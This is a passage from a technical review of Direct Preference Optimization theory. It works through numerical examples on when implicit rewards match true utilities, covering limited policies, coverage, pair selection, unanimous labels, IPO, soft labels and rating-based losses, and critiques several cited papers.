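If the other two pairs are equally common, the order of y₁ and y₂ reverses once the pair y₁–y₃ makes up more than about 65% of the data. Solving the equation for several mixtures gives these implicit reward differences:

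| n₁₂ : n₁₃ : n₂₃ | α | y₂ minus y₁ (true gap 1) | y₁ minus y₃ (true gap 1) | y₂ minus y₃ (true gap 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | −0.49 | 0.98 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.85 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0 : 1 : 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

With the same utilities and flawless labellers, the gap between y₂ and y₁ can therefore take any value from −2 to 4, depending only on which pairs are compared. None of the mixtures orders all the responses correctly. A negative α correctly puts y₂, the best response, first but wrongly puts y₁ below y₃, while a positive α puts y₂ last.

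The reversal happens because this policy can raise y₁ relative to y₃ only by lowering y₂ by the same factor. When most of the data compare y₁ with y₃, doing so reduces the loss. With the mixture 1 : 10 : 1 and β = 1, the trained probabilities are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the expected utility falls from 1 to 0.90. Any positive α lowers the expected utility, so with the last two mixtures in the table, training on perfect labels makes the policy worse.

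### Correcting the policy without correcting the implicit reward

The correction, called AuxDPO, starts from what the two-stage method would do with the same limited policy. Near the reference policy, the second stage moves the parameters in a direction given by

Σ π_ref(y) U(y) ∇log π_ref(y),

where the gradient ∇log π_ref(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. In the example the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the sum is (U(y₁) − U(y₂))/3, or −1/3. To get the size of the move, we divide by β and by the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the policy changes with its parameters and is 2/3 here. The result is θ = −1/(2β), or α = −0.5.

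The utility of y₃ doesn't affect the second-stage policy. Any two utility functions with the same gap between y₁ and y₂ lead to the same policy. More generally, adding a vector δ to the utilities leaves the policy unchanged if Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) is zero. These vectors form the null space, which in the example consists of the vectors whose first two entries are equal.

AuxDPO puts this freedom into the loss. It replaces r̂(y) with r̂(y) + δ(y), requires δ to stay in the null space, and minimises over θ and δ together. The true utilities then fit exactly:

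[1, 2, 0] = [−0.5, 0.5, 0] + [1.5, 1.5, 0].

The first vector on the right is the implicit reward at α = −0.5, and the second is δ. Since the fit is perfect, the pair frequencies do not affect the result as long as the comparisons are connected. After training, one discards δ and keeps the policy.

This repairs the policy but doesn't restore reward-utility equivalence. The sum r̂ + δ has the right differences, but the implicit reward alone still puts y₂ only 0.5 above y₃ instead of 2, and still puts y₁ below y₃. An auditor who computed implicit rewards from the corrected policy would be misled, even though the policy is the one the two-stage method would have found.

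The derivation also relies on a large β, which keeps the policy near its reference. At β = 1, the best policy in the example has α of about −1.0, while the correction gives −0.5, which is in the right direction but only about half as far. In practice, β is usually even smaller, at 0.1 or less.

The working algorithm differs from the theory in a second way. In theory, δ has an entry for every possible response. These entries far outnumber the parameters, so the null space is large. In the algorithm, δ has an entry only for each response in the dataset, and Gopalan and colleagues expect these to be far fewer than the parameters. The null space may then contain only zero, which would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. They replace the strict requirement that δ lie in the null space with a penalty on each batch of data, and they force δ away from zero. The proof doesn't fully account for any gains this version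 shows in their tests.

### When DPO or the two-stage method does better

A limited policy hurts DPO more than the two-stage method, but the two-stage method is vulnerable to a limited reward model. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation and scoring each final policy by its expected true utility minus the KL penalty. The reward class is the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent, and the policy class is the set of policies that the policy model can represent.

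| Reward class contains the true utility? | Policy class contains the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | The two-stage method is never worse and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | Equal if the two classes allow the same reward differences; if one class is strictly larger, either method can win |

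The second row follows almost directly from the definitions. The two-stage method learns the true utility and then searches the class for the policy with the highest score. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the labels, but a policy can predict labels well and still score badly. In the three-response example, DPO settles at α = −0.43 even when all pairs are equally common, while the best value for large β is −0.5.

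We can get the third row by moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model. Suppose the policy can give the three responses any probabilities, but the reward model can only produce multiples of [1, −1, 0]. With equal frequencies, it would score the responses −0.43, 0.43 and 0. The second stage would then make y₃ more likely than y₁, though y₁ is better. DPO would recover the utility differences exactly because it doesn't use a reward model.

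In the last row, if the two classes allow the same reward differences, both methods fit the same functions to the same labels and get the same answer. The second stage then adds nothing, because the policy with those implicit rewards is already optimal for that reward.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder task than a reward model, because a reward model has to score only a finished text, while a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that might follow. Suppose a response has two tokens and its utility is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. Under the reference policy, a good second token follows the first token "a" 90% of the time and the first token "b" 10% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy must multiply the reference policy's odds of "a" over "b" by (0.9e + 0.1)/(0.1e + 0.9), or about 2.2, although the utility doesn't depend on the first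 token. The policy has to learn this adjustment as well as the utility, so the second row is more plausible than the third for language models when the reward model and the policy are the same size.

But developers often use a reward model and a policy of different sizes. Shi and colleagues cite an early RLHF system whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose policy had 175 billion, which favours the third row. The theorems show that either method can lose, but not which one loses for a given pair of networks.

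The extra burden on the policy also affects how much data it needs. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task with d features, only k of which affect the reward of the first token. From n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's squared error is at least of order d/n. The DPO bound shrinks faster as n grows, so the bounds separate the methods only while n is below about d²/(k log d). Ignoring constants, that is about 29,000 comparisons for 1,000 features of which 5 matter. Beyond that point, the bounds don't establish which method is more accurate.

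### Comparisons in separate groups

Now suppose the policy is unrestricted, so it can represent any probability distribution over the responses. There are four responses, A, B, C and D, with utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The data include as many comparisons of A with B and of C with D as we like, but none across the two pairs.

The loss is at its minimum when the implicit reward of A is 1 above that of B, and that of C is 1 above that of D. Nothing in the loss refers to the offset between the two pairs. If s is the total probability of A and B, any s between 0 and 1 achieves the minimum, provided that the policy splits each pair's probability 73 to 27:

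| Total probability of A and B | A | B | C | D | Implicit reward of A minus C (true gap 2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 2.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.24 | −2.2 | 0.93 |

All three policies have the same loss. The first is optimal. The third produces the worst response, D, more than three times as often as the best, A, and its expected utility is below the reference policy's 1.5. Adding one more type of comparison, such as B against C, would rule out the second and third.

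The loss doesn't distinguish among these policies, so the result depends on the training procedure. Suppose training adjusts a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Each gradient step on a pair then raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so the average change within each pair stays at zero. Training therefore ends at the middle row, where A and C have the same implicit reward. In this case the implicit reward measures how much better a response is than the average of its own group, but not how the groups compare.

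Real datasets are closer to this case than to full coverage. For instance, each conversation in the Anthropic dialogue data has one pair of replies, so no comparison connects that pair to any other possible reply to the same prompt.

### A response that nobody compared

The extreme case is a response that appears in no comparison. Suppose the data compare A with B but don't include C. The loss stays the same if we multiply the probabilities of A and B by the same factor and give the rest to C, so C can have any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

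Such a shift changes implicit rewards very little. At β = 0.1, cutting the combined probability of A and B from 99% to 1% lowers each of their implicit rewards by only 0.46 and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that seems to rule this out: a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an uncompared response unchanged. They are right that the loss contains no term that directly raises or lowers that probability. But their proof treats each response's probability as separately adjustable and ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

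We can test the theorem with separately adjustable scores again. Let the reference probabilities of A, B and C be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, let A's utility be 1 above B's, and let β be 1. Training raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so C has gained 6 percentage points even though it appeared in no comparisons. Its implicit reward is 0.19, halfway between those of A and B, and would be the same whatever C's utility was.

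### Coverage, and why it isn't enough

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this problem into a condition on the data. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy. Their global coverage condition requires a constant C such that, for every policy π in the class, every prompt and every response,

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C.

The condition holds if, for example, the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 1/C. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall from the optimal score is provably at most of order C√ε. Here ε is the average squared error of DPO's implicit rewards on responses drawn from the reference policy, after adjustment for the prompt constant.

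Without global coverage, there is no guarantee. In the counterexample, the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. If we start from the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ by 0.01 each, with β = 0.1, both probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. The difference between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ is still exactly right, and ε is only 0.0001. But the policy now produces y₃, which the reference policy never does, so its KL divergence is infinite and its score is minus infinity.

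A language model gives every text some probability, so the infinity never occurs in practice, but the finite penalty can still be large. Suppose the reference probability of y₃ is 10⁻⁶⁰, a realistic value for a long response. A policy that gives y₃ a probability of 9.5% then incurs a penalty of about 1.3 units of reward at β = 0.1, and an error of 0.01 is enough to cause this. For the same reason, C could be as large as 10⁶⁰ for an unrestricted policy, which would make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

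The two-stage method can work with less coverage. Its second stage draws responses from the current policy, so the KL penalty rises when probability moves to y₃. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′, the trained policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference policy. Coverage then matters only for policies within that distance. Without the bound on the reward model, an unlimited reward for y₃ would bring the counterexample back. Even with the bound, the reward assigned to a response that nobody compared is a guess. The bound limits how far a bad guess can shift the policy, but the response's utility remains unknown.

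Their algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds the same kind of penalty to DPO, using unlabelled responses from the current policy. This discourages drift towards y₃ but can't recover an undetermined offset. Among the four-response policies with equal loss, the penalty favours the one closest to the reference policy, which is in the middle row of the table and is not optimal. The penalty also generally pulls the compared differences below their true values, because at the minimum of the DPO loss it still pushes towards the reference policy.

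A limited policy can fill the gaps that an unrestricted one leaves open. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features [1, 0], [½, ½] and [0, 1], and a policy whose implicit rewards are a weighted sum of the features. The step from the first response to the second changes the features by exactly as much as the step from the second to the third. Comparing the first two therefore also determines the third. If the weights behind the utility are 1 and 10, the utilities are 1, 5.5 and 10, and DPO correctly raises the third response, which is the best, without ever seeing it. (The published example has the weights the other way round, which makes the unseen response the worst, so its probability should fall.)

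The feature structure that lets a network generalise to uncompared responses also produces errors when the utility doesn't fit that structure. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, comparing only y₁ with y₃ also determines the policy's implicit reward for y₂. At α = 1, the policy fits the compared pair perfectly but places y₂ 1 below y₃, when its utility is 2 above.

Gopalan and colleagues argue from their example that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO to succeed. Their reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so the condition holds with C = 3, yet DPO can still reverse the order. This doesn't contradict the guarantee from Song and colleagues, which also requires a small error ε. A policy limited to multiples of [1, −1, 0] can't have a small error on these utilities. The example also depends on a lopsided choice of pairs. If pairs were drawn from the uniform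 reference policy, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would put y₂ first. But Gopalan and colleagues are right that coverage isn't sufficient alone, because it only limits how much the errors on compared responses can grow elsewhere, and something else has to make those errors small.

### Choosing which pairs to label

One remedy for missing comparisons is to choose more carefully which pairs to compare. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating a large pool of responses for each prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs, because responses are cheap to generate but expensive to label.

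They treat the responses as points in a graph and the possible comparisons as lines between them. A design is a rule for how often to label each line. For each pair, they compute how the implicit reward difference would change with each parameter of the policy. A design has coverage if every parameter change that would alter some implicit reward difference within the pool would also alter the difference for at least one labelled pair. For an unrestricted policy, this means the labelled lines must connect all the responses. In the four-response example, raising the scores of A and B equally while lowering those of C and D equally changes neither compared difference, so the design lacks coverage.

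Their main theorem shows that, for large enough n, DPO's policy after n labels falls short of the optimal score by at most a constant times tr(I Σ⁺)/n, and that no method can beat a similar expression on average. Σ measures how much information the design provides about each direction in parameter space, and Σ⁺ is its inverse on the directions that the comparisons can identify. The matrix I is the Fisher information of the optimal policy, which measures how much each direction affects the policy's behaviour. The trace, tr, adds up the uncertainty across directions, with more weight on those that affect behaviour more.

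For an unrestricted policy, the criterion is a weighted average of the uncertainty about the difference between each pair of responses. Suppose that the optimal policy gives four responses roughly equal probability. If we use all labels on the chain A–B, B–C and C–D, each link gets a third of them. If we measure a link's uncertainty as 1 divided by its share of labels, the uncertainty is 3 for neighbours, 6 for responses two links apart, and 9 for A and D. The average over the six pairs is 5. If we instead spread the labels evenly over all six pairs, each pair gets a sixth, but indirect comparisons through the other responses add evidence and reduce every pair's uncertainty to 3. The chain is connected and would give the right answer with unlimited data, but it needs about 67% more labels for the same accuracy.

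The best design depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues prove that the reference policy can replace it with little loss if the two are close. They also assume realizability, so a better choice of pairs can't correct a policy that is unable to represent the utility. The pool comes from the reference policy, so a good response outside the pool still depends on extrapolation.

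### Comparing responses from the current policy

Another remedy is to collect comparisons in rounds, drawing each round's responses from the latest policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this for policies whose implicit rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and assume that the policy class contains the target. Their coverage number, C, is large when the sampling policy rarely produces the responses that would distinguish the target from other candidate policies.

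In the worst case, any method that draws all its pairs from the reference policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error in the weights to ε. A method that samples from the current policy still needs about C comparisons in its first batch, which also comes from the reference policy. But the policy trained on that batch is closer to the target and produces informative responses more often, so the next batch of the same size provides more information. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round, down to a floor that depends on the batch size. The total is about R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R bounds the size of the weights. If C is 10,000, R is 10 and ε is 0.1, then, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, sampling only from the reference policy takes about 1,000,000 comparisons, and sampling from the current policy takes about 46,000.

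Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from a fixed design that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. Two rounds are then enough. However, computing that design requires the features of every possible response to every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of candidates but not for all the texts a language model could write.

New comparisons help less when the policy class is too small. Shi and colleagues prove that in this setting, even if the reward model can represent the utility, DPO with fresh samples can still do worse than the two-stage method. This happens in the three-response example when β is large. The policy stays close to uniform, so pairs drawn from it remain about equally common, and DPO stays at α = −0.43 instead of −0.5. But when the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, Shi and colleagues find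 cases in which fresh samples let DPO beat the two-stage method.

When training proceeds in rounds and each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the changes accumulate, as Kim and colleagues point out. If every round is solved perfectly, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(K·U(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the original reference policy. After three rounds, the implicit reward differences measured against that original policy are three times the utility differences, even with perfect labels, full coverage and an unrestricted policy. Keeping the original reference policy in the loss throughout avoids this.

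## Finite data and labels that always favour the higher utility

Even if a policy can represent any utility and the comparisons connect every response, only reversals, the labels that favour the worse response, show how large a utility gap is. Suppose labellers compare y₁ with y₂ n times and choose y₁ k times. The DPO loss is then lowest at d = log[k/(n−k)], where d is again the implicit reward difference. Seven wins out of ten give d = 0.85. Ten out of ten give no finite value, and this outcome is common when gaps are large or labels are few:

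| True utility gap | Chance that 1 label is unanimous | Chance that 10 labels are unanimous | Chance that 100 labels are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 100% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 83% | 16% |
| 6 | 100% | 98% | 78% |

The first column matters most in practice, because datasets such as Anthropic's dialogue data have a single label for each pair.

### A loss without a minimum

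If y₁ wins every comparison, the loss for the pair is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows and has no minimum. The loss is 0.313 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10.

The value of d at the end of training then depends on how long training lasted. Suppose that each of two responses has its own adjustable score and that gradient descent takes small steps. After a training time t (the number of steps multiplied by their size), d satisfies

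d + e^d = 1 + 2β²t.

The utility gap doesn't appear in this equation. Solving it for two values of β gives:

| Training time t | d at β = 1 | d at β = 0.1 | Change in the policy's log-ratio at β = 1 | Change in the policy's log-ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 14.5 | 99 |

β is supposed to fix how far the policy moves for a given utility gap. Here it affects only the speed of a movement that has no end.

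*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the log-odds. Raising a preference rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much log-odds as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. At a rate of exactly 1 the log-odds are infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability at any β. The observed rate can be 1 even when the true rate is lower. If the true rate is 0.8, three labels will all favour the better response about half the time.

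They argue that the two-stage method is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the unanimous labels and returns finite rewards. When rewards are finite, the KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model. The same paper proves that the two methods share an optimal policy even when choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the proof assumes that the loss has a minimum.

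One simulation used three responses and three labels: A over B, B over C, and A over C. After 18,000 optimisation steps, the DPO policy always produced A at every regularisation strength tested. A second simulation is meant to show that DPO eliminates a response that never wins, but the dataset as printed can't show this because it contains only one win for A over B and one for B over A. The loss on those two records is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards, and it has no term for C. Adding a record in which C loses to A would produce the result.

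Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version for whole datasets. They assume that every response appears in only one pair, each pair has one label, and each response has its own parameter. Minimising the loss then drives every rejected response's probability to zero relative to that of the chosen one, for any β. The chosen responses' probabilities only have to stay above zero. Suppose the reference policy gives a chosen, a rejected and an unseen response a probability of one third each, and β is 0.1. A policy that gives them probabilities of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴³ and the remainder has d = 9.2 and a loss of 0.0001, although it almost never produces the chosen response.

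Fisch and colleagues consider these assumptions close to reality, since language models have far more parameters than their datasets have labels. But real networks share parameters across responses, so one label per pair can be enough if the labels are random and the network generalises instead of memorising them. Suppose a network must give the same d to 100 pairs that each have one label and a utility gap of 1. On average, 27 of the labels will favour the worse response, so d will settle near 1.

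Pooling doesn't help when the labels always favour the higher utility, because there are no reversals to pool. If some policy has implicit rewards equal to the utilities, tripling those rewards keeps every pair in the right order and lowers the loss on all of them. A more flexible network makes it easier to scale up the rewards in this way. If a network is too limited to order every pair correctly, the loss may have a finite minimum, but the network's errors then determine the scale of the implicit rewards.

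Such labels also don't show the relative sizes of the utility gaps. Suppose the better response wins every comparison among A, B and C from the proof, which have utilities 1, 0.4 and 0. If all three pairs are equally common and each response has its own score, the A–B and B–C score gaps enter the loss in the same way. Both start at zero, so they stay equal throughout training, although the utility gaps are 0.6 and 0.4. Training would be identical if the utilities were 1, 0.999 and 0.

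### The squared loss of IPO

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the preference rate itself. A response's reward is then its win rate, the probability that a labeller prefers it to a response drawn from the policy that supplied the comparisons. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy.

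In the notation used here, the IPO loss on a record is (d − ½)², multiplied by a constant. If y₁ wins a share p of the comparisons, the average loss is

p(d − ½)² + (1−p)(d + ½)²,

which is lowest at d = p − ½. Unanimous labels give d = ½. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy then chooses the winner with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1.

With more than two responses, and pairs drawn independently from the sampling policy, the implicit reward difference at IPO's optimum equals the difference in win rates, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. Unlike a utility difference, a win-rate difference depends on which other responses the sampling policy produces and how often. For example, if three responses have utilities 10, 5 and 0, both neighbouring utility gaps are 5. If the sampling policy produces the three equally often, both neighbouring win-rate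 gaps are 0.33. If it produces the worst response 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the win-rate gap is 0.10 between the best and the middle response and 0.44 between the middle and the worst.

When utility gaps are small, win-rate gaps are nearly proportional to them. With utilities of 1, 0.4 and 0 and equal sampling, the win-rate gaps are 0.141 and 0.094, the same 3 to 2 ratio as the utility gaps of 0.6 and 0.4. This again requires some labels to favour the lower utility. If every pair has a single label and the network memorises it, IPO assigns every pair an implicit reward difference of ½. This prevents a runaway policy, but the implicit rewards still contain no information about the sizes of the utility gaps.

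### How the continuous-utility dataset was built

The data behind *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* are a clear case of labels without reversals. The language model that scores the 3,600 original solutions has 7 billion parameters, and it also chooses how much weight correctness, efficiency and coherence get. Mohsin and colleagues had the base model rewrite the 1,247 solutions that scored below 0.4, for up to five rounds, and kept a rewrite only if it raised the score. They then built pairs in two stages:

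| Stage | Pairs | What the pairs compare | Mean score gap | Reversals expected under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,150 | The best original solution with each of the other seven | 0.214 | 45% |
| Second | 2,680 | About six pairs per problem, with small gaps deliberately included | 0.244 | 44% |
| Both | 5,830 | | 0.228 | 44% |

The main text gives a mean gap of 0.35 for the first stage, but the dataset statistics in the appendix give 0.214. The second stage is supposed to compare solutions that use the same strategy, but 1,989 of its pairs consist of two original solutions. Each strategy produced only one original solution per problem, so those pairs must compare solutions from different strategies.

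Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 2,580 of the 5,830 labels would therefore be reversals, but none are. The only training loss that Mohsin and colleagues state is the ordinary −log σ(d), with the higher-scoring solution as the winner and no weight or soft label. With this loss, the scores determine only which pairs enter the dataset and which solution wins. However, an overview diagram calls the method "utility-weighted DPO training", which suggests that the scores also enter the loss.

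For these data, the global minimum in their Lemma 3.3 doesn't exist. The lemma therefore doesn't determine how large the implicit reward differences will be after training, and it can't explain the close linear fit they report between implicit reward and score.

The first stage doesn't determine a full ranking. Each of the seven weaker solutions appears in only one comparison, which it loses to the best solution. If every solution had its own adjustable score, training would treat all seven identically and give the second best the same implicit reward as the worst. Any ordering among the seven must come from the second stage or from generalisation across problems.

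### Soft labels

When scores or repeated votes are available, one can put a probability into the loss in place of a winner. Such a soft label, p̂, estimates how often people would prefer y₁. Conservative DPO uses the loss

−p̂ log σ(d) − (1−p̂) log σ(−d).

This loss has the same form as the population loss in the proof, so it reaches its minimum at the log-odds of p̂. Whether that value equals the utility difference depends on where p̂ came from.

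If p̂ is a share of votes, its log-odds are a utility difference only if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and unanimous votes make the gap infinite again. If p̂ is instead computed as σ(s) from a score gap s, taking the log-odds undoes σ, so the minimum is d = s regardless of how people choose. For example, a gap of 0.228 becomes a soft label of 0.557, and minimizing the loss recovers 0.228. This would have given Mohsin and colleagues the result in their lemma without random labels. The scores must still measure utility on the right scale, and the fact that they lie between 0 and 1 doesn't establish that one point equals one unit of log-odds.

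Some losses with soft labels have no finite minimum. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes the loss −log σ((2p̂−1)d). The factor 2p̂ − 1 shrinks the gradient for uncertain pairs and makes it zero for ties. But for any p̂ above ½, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes d towards infinity for a pair with p̂ = 0.55 as it does for one with p̂ = 0.95, only more slowly.

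The paper's case against conservative DPO rests partly on a simulation with 100 possible actions and a known linear reward. The training data had two peaks, one of them in a region of low reward. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy was most likely to choose actions from that region, while ordinary DPO and the geometric version moved to actions with high reward. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric loss if the aim is a policy whose most likely answer has a high reward. However, the optimal policy can favour worse responses when the reference policy favours them strongly, so conservative DPO's choice of low-reward actions isn't an error in the implicit reward.

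*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also objects, incorrectly, that conservative DPO forces the two responses to have equal likelihoods when p̂ = ½. It equalises their implicit rewards, which keeps the ratio of their probabilities at its value under the reference policy. These rewards are already equal at the start of training, so a tied pair has no effect until training on other pairs makes them unequal.

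### Regressing on score differences

A more direct approach is to skip preference probabilities. In reward distillation, Fisch and colleagues take an explicit reward model r and train the policy with the squared loss

[d − (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))]².

The loss is minimised when the difference in the policy's implicit reward between two responses equals the difference in their reward under the reward model r. The pairs need no labels, so developers can use any responses that r can score. If the pairs are sufficiently diverse, minimising this loss is provably equivalent to optimising the penalised objective for r.

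The regression itself doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. But if developers trained the reward model r on human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, r relies on that assumption and has the same problem with unanimous labels. The advantage is that they can regularise r before training the policy to match it. Fisch and colleagues also train against a family of plausible reward models, to guard against errors in any one of them. The implicit reward then depends on this safeguard as well as the estimated utility.

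*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similarly named method that also regresses on reward differences, but predicts them with a separate output added to the network. The policy's log-ratio doesn't appear in that regression, and the method uses no reference policy, so a perfect fit gives no information about the implicit reward. The paper also reports that the two scores are equal in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model scores the responses. On such a pair, a single hard label pushes d towards infinity, while regression on the scores sets it to zero.

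Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine labels with a rating gap s, the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. Their first method, RDPO, has the loss

−log σ( d − (β/β₁)s ),

where a smaller β₁ puts more trust in the ratings. With Bradley-Terry labels, the minimum is d = ΔU + (β/β₁)s, where ΔU is the utility difference. If the ratings are exact, so that s = ΔU, the implicit reward difference is (1 + β/β₁) times the utility difference. In their experiments both parameters were 0.1, which would double it. Computing the implicit reward with ββ₁/(β+β₁), or 0.05, in place of β would restore the equality. But if the better response always wins, RDPO has no finite minimum, just like DPO. The theory avoids this by restricting the policies to a bounded range of implicit rewards.

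Their second method, ML-RDPO, adds the distillation loss to the DPO loss:

−log σ(d) + (s − d)²/(2V),

where V is the assumed variance of the ratings. This derivation needs the Bradley-Terry model for the labels and normally distributed errors for the ratings. If both hold and the ratings are right on average, the minimum is the utility difference for any V. If the higher rating always wins, the minimum is still finite, at d = s + V(1 − σ(d)). A third method, RIPO, replaces RDPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss.

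The differences are easiest to see on one pair with a score gap of 0.228 in which the higher score always wins:

| Loss | Implicit reward difference at the minimum | Needs the Bradley-Terry model to recover utility? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None (grows without limit) | Yes |
| IPO | 0.5 | Estimates win rates instead |
| Soft label σ(s), conservative DPO | 0.228 | No, if scores measure utility |
| Soft label σ(s), geometric DPO | None | No finite estimate |
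| Reward distillation | 0.228 | No, if rewards measure utility |
| RDPO | None | Yes, for the labels |
| ML-RDPO, V = 0.01 | 0.232 | Yes, for the labels |
| RIPO, β = β₁ | 0.728 | Estimates a win rate plus a rating |

With V = 0.01, the value Viano and colleagues used, the ratings almost entirely determine the result of ML-RDPO. With V = 1, the same pair would have a minimum at 0.59.

### Why large gaps need more labels

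Suppose now that the labels do follow the Bradley-Terry model. With n labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

1/√(n p(1−p)),

where p is the probability that y₁ wins. The product p(1−p) is largest for an even split. For large gaps it shrinks roughly as e^(−gap), because nearly all the information is in the rare reversals. The number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 therefore rises steeply:

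| Utility gap | Share of reversals | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 |
| 2 | 12% | 950 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5,700 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 41,000 |

Fewer labels are needed if the dataset contains responses with intermediate utilities. If two such responses divide a gap of 6 into three steps of 2, about 2,900 labels on each step, or about 8,600 in total, give the same standard error for the whole gap as 41,000 labels comparing the original two responses directly. With steps of a fixed size, the total grows with the square of the gap instead of exponentially.

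Viano and colleagues give the corresponding bound for a whole policy. DPO's shortfall from the optimal score is at most of order

√( C R² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / N ).

Here R is the largest possible utility, N is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures coverage. Raising R from 1 to 3 makes this bound require about 27,000 times as many comparisons. For ML-RDPO, the factor R²e^(4R) can fall to R² + V. A rating measures a large gap as easily as a small one, so there is no exponential term as long as the ratings are right on average.

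These are upper bounds, so they don't show that DPO needs 27,000 times as much data. A good policy may also need less precision than a good estimate of utility. At β = 1 and with equal reference probabilities, mistaking a utility gap of 8 for 6 raises the probability of the worse response from 0.03% to 0.25%. This hardly changes the policy's expected utility, but anyone reading the implicit reward as utility would misjudge the gap by 2 units.

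### The claimed saving from continuous utilities

Mohsin and colleagues claim that observing utilities directly reduces the data needed by a factor that grows in proportion to K log K, where K is the number of solutions per problem. For K = 8, they say the reduction is about 24-fold.

On one side of this comparison, each observation gives the exact utility of one solution, so eight observations give the full ranking and the size of every gap. On the other, each observation shows only which of two solutions has the higher utility. No number of those observations can determine the size of a gap, so for reward-utility equivalence, the advantage of exact utilities can't be expressed as a factor in the number of observations. The theorem covers only the number of observations needed to recover the ranking.

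The theorem also assumes that pairs are drawn at random with replacement. Eight solutions form 28 pairs, and seeing all of them takes about 110 draws on average. The proof uses this count, although a ranking requires only the seven comparisons between neighbours in the order, which can't be inferred from other comparisons. Drawing all seven takes about 73 draws on average. For K solutions, both averages grow as K² log K, so the theorem's growth rate is right under its assumption.

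But the assumption is wasteful when the labels contain no randomness, because repeating a comparison adds no information. Labelling each pair once takes 28 comparisons, 3.5 times as many as the eight scores. The pairs can all be chosen in advance, so this works even when labels arrive in one batch. A sorting algorithm that chooses each pair after seeing earlier results needs at most 17. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that sorting would remove most of the saving but consider it impractical for batches of labels.

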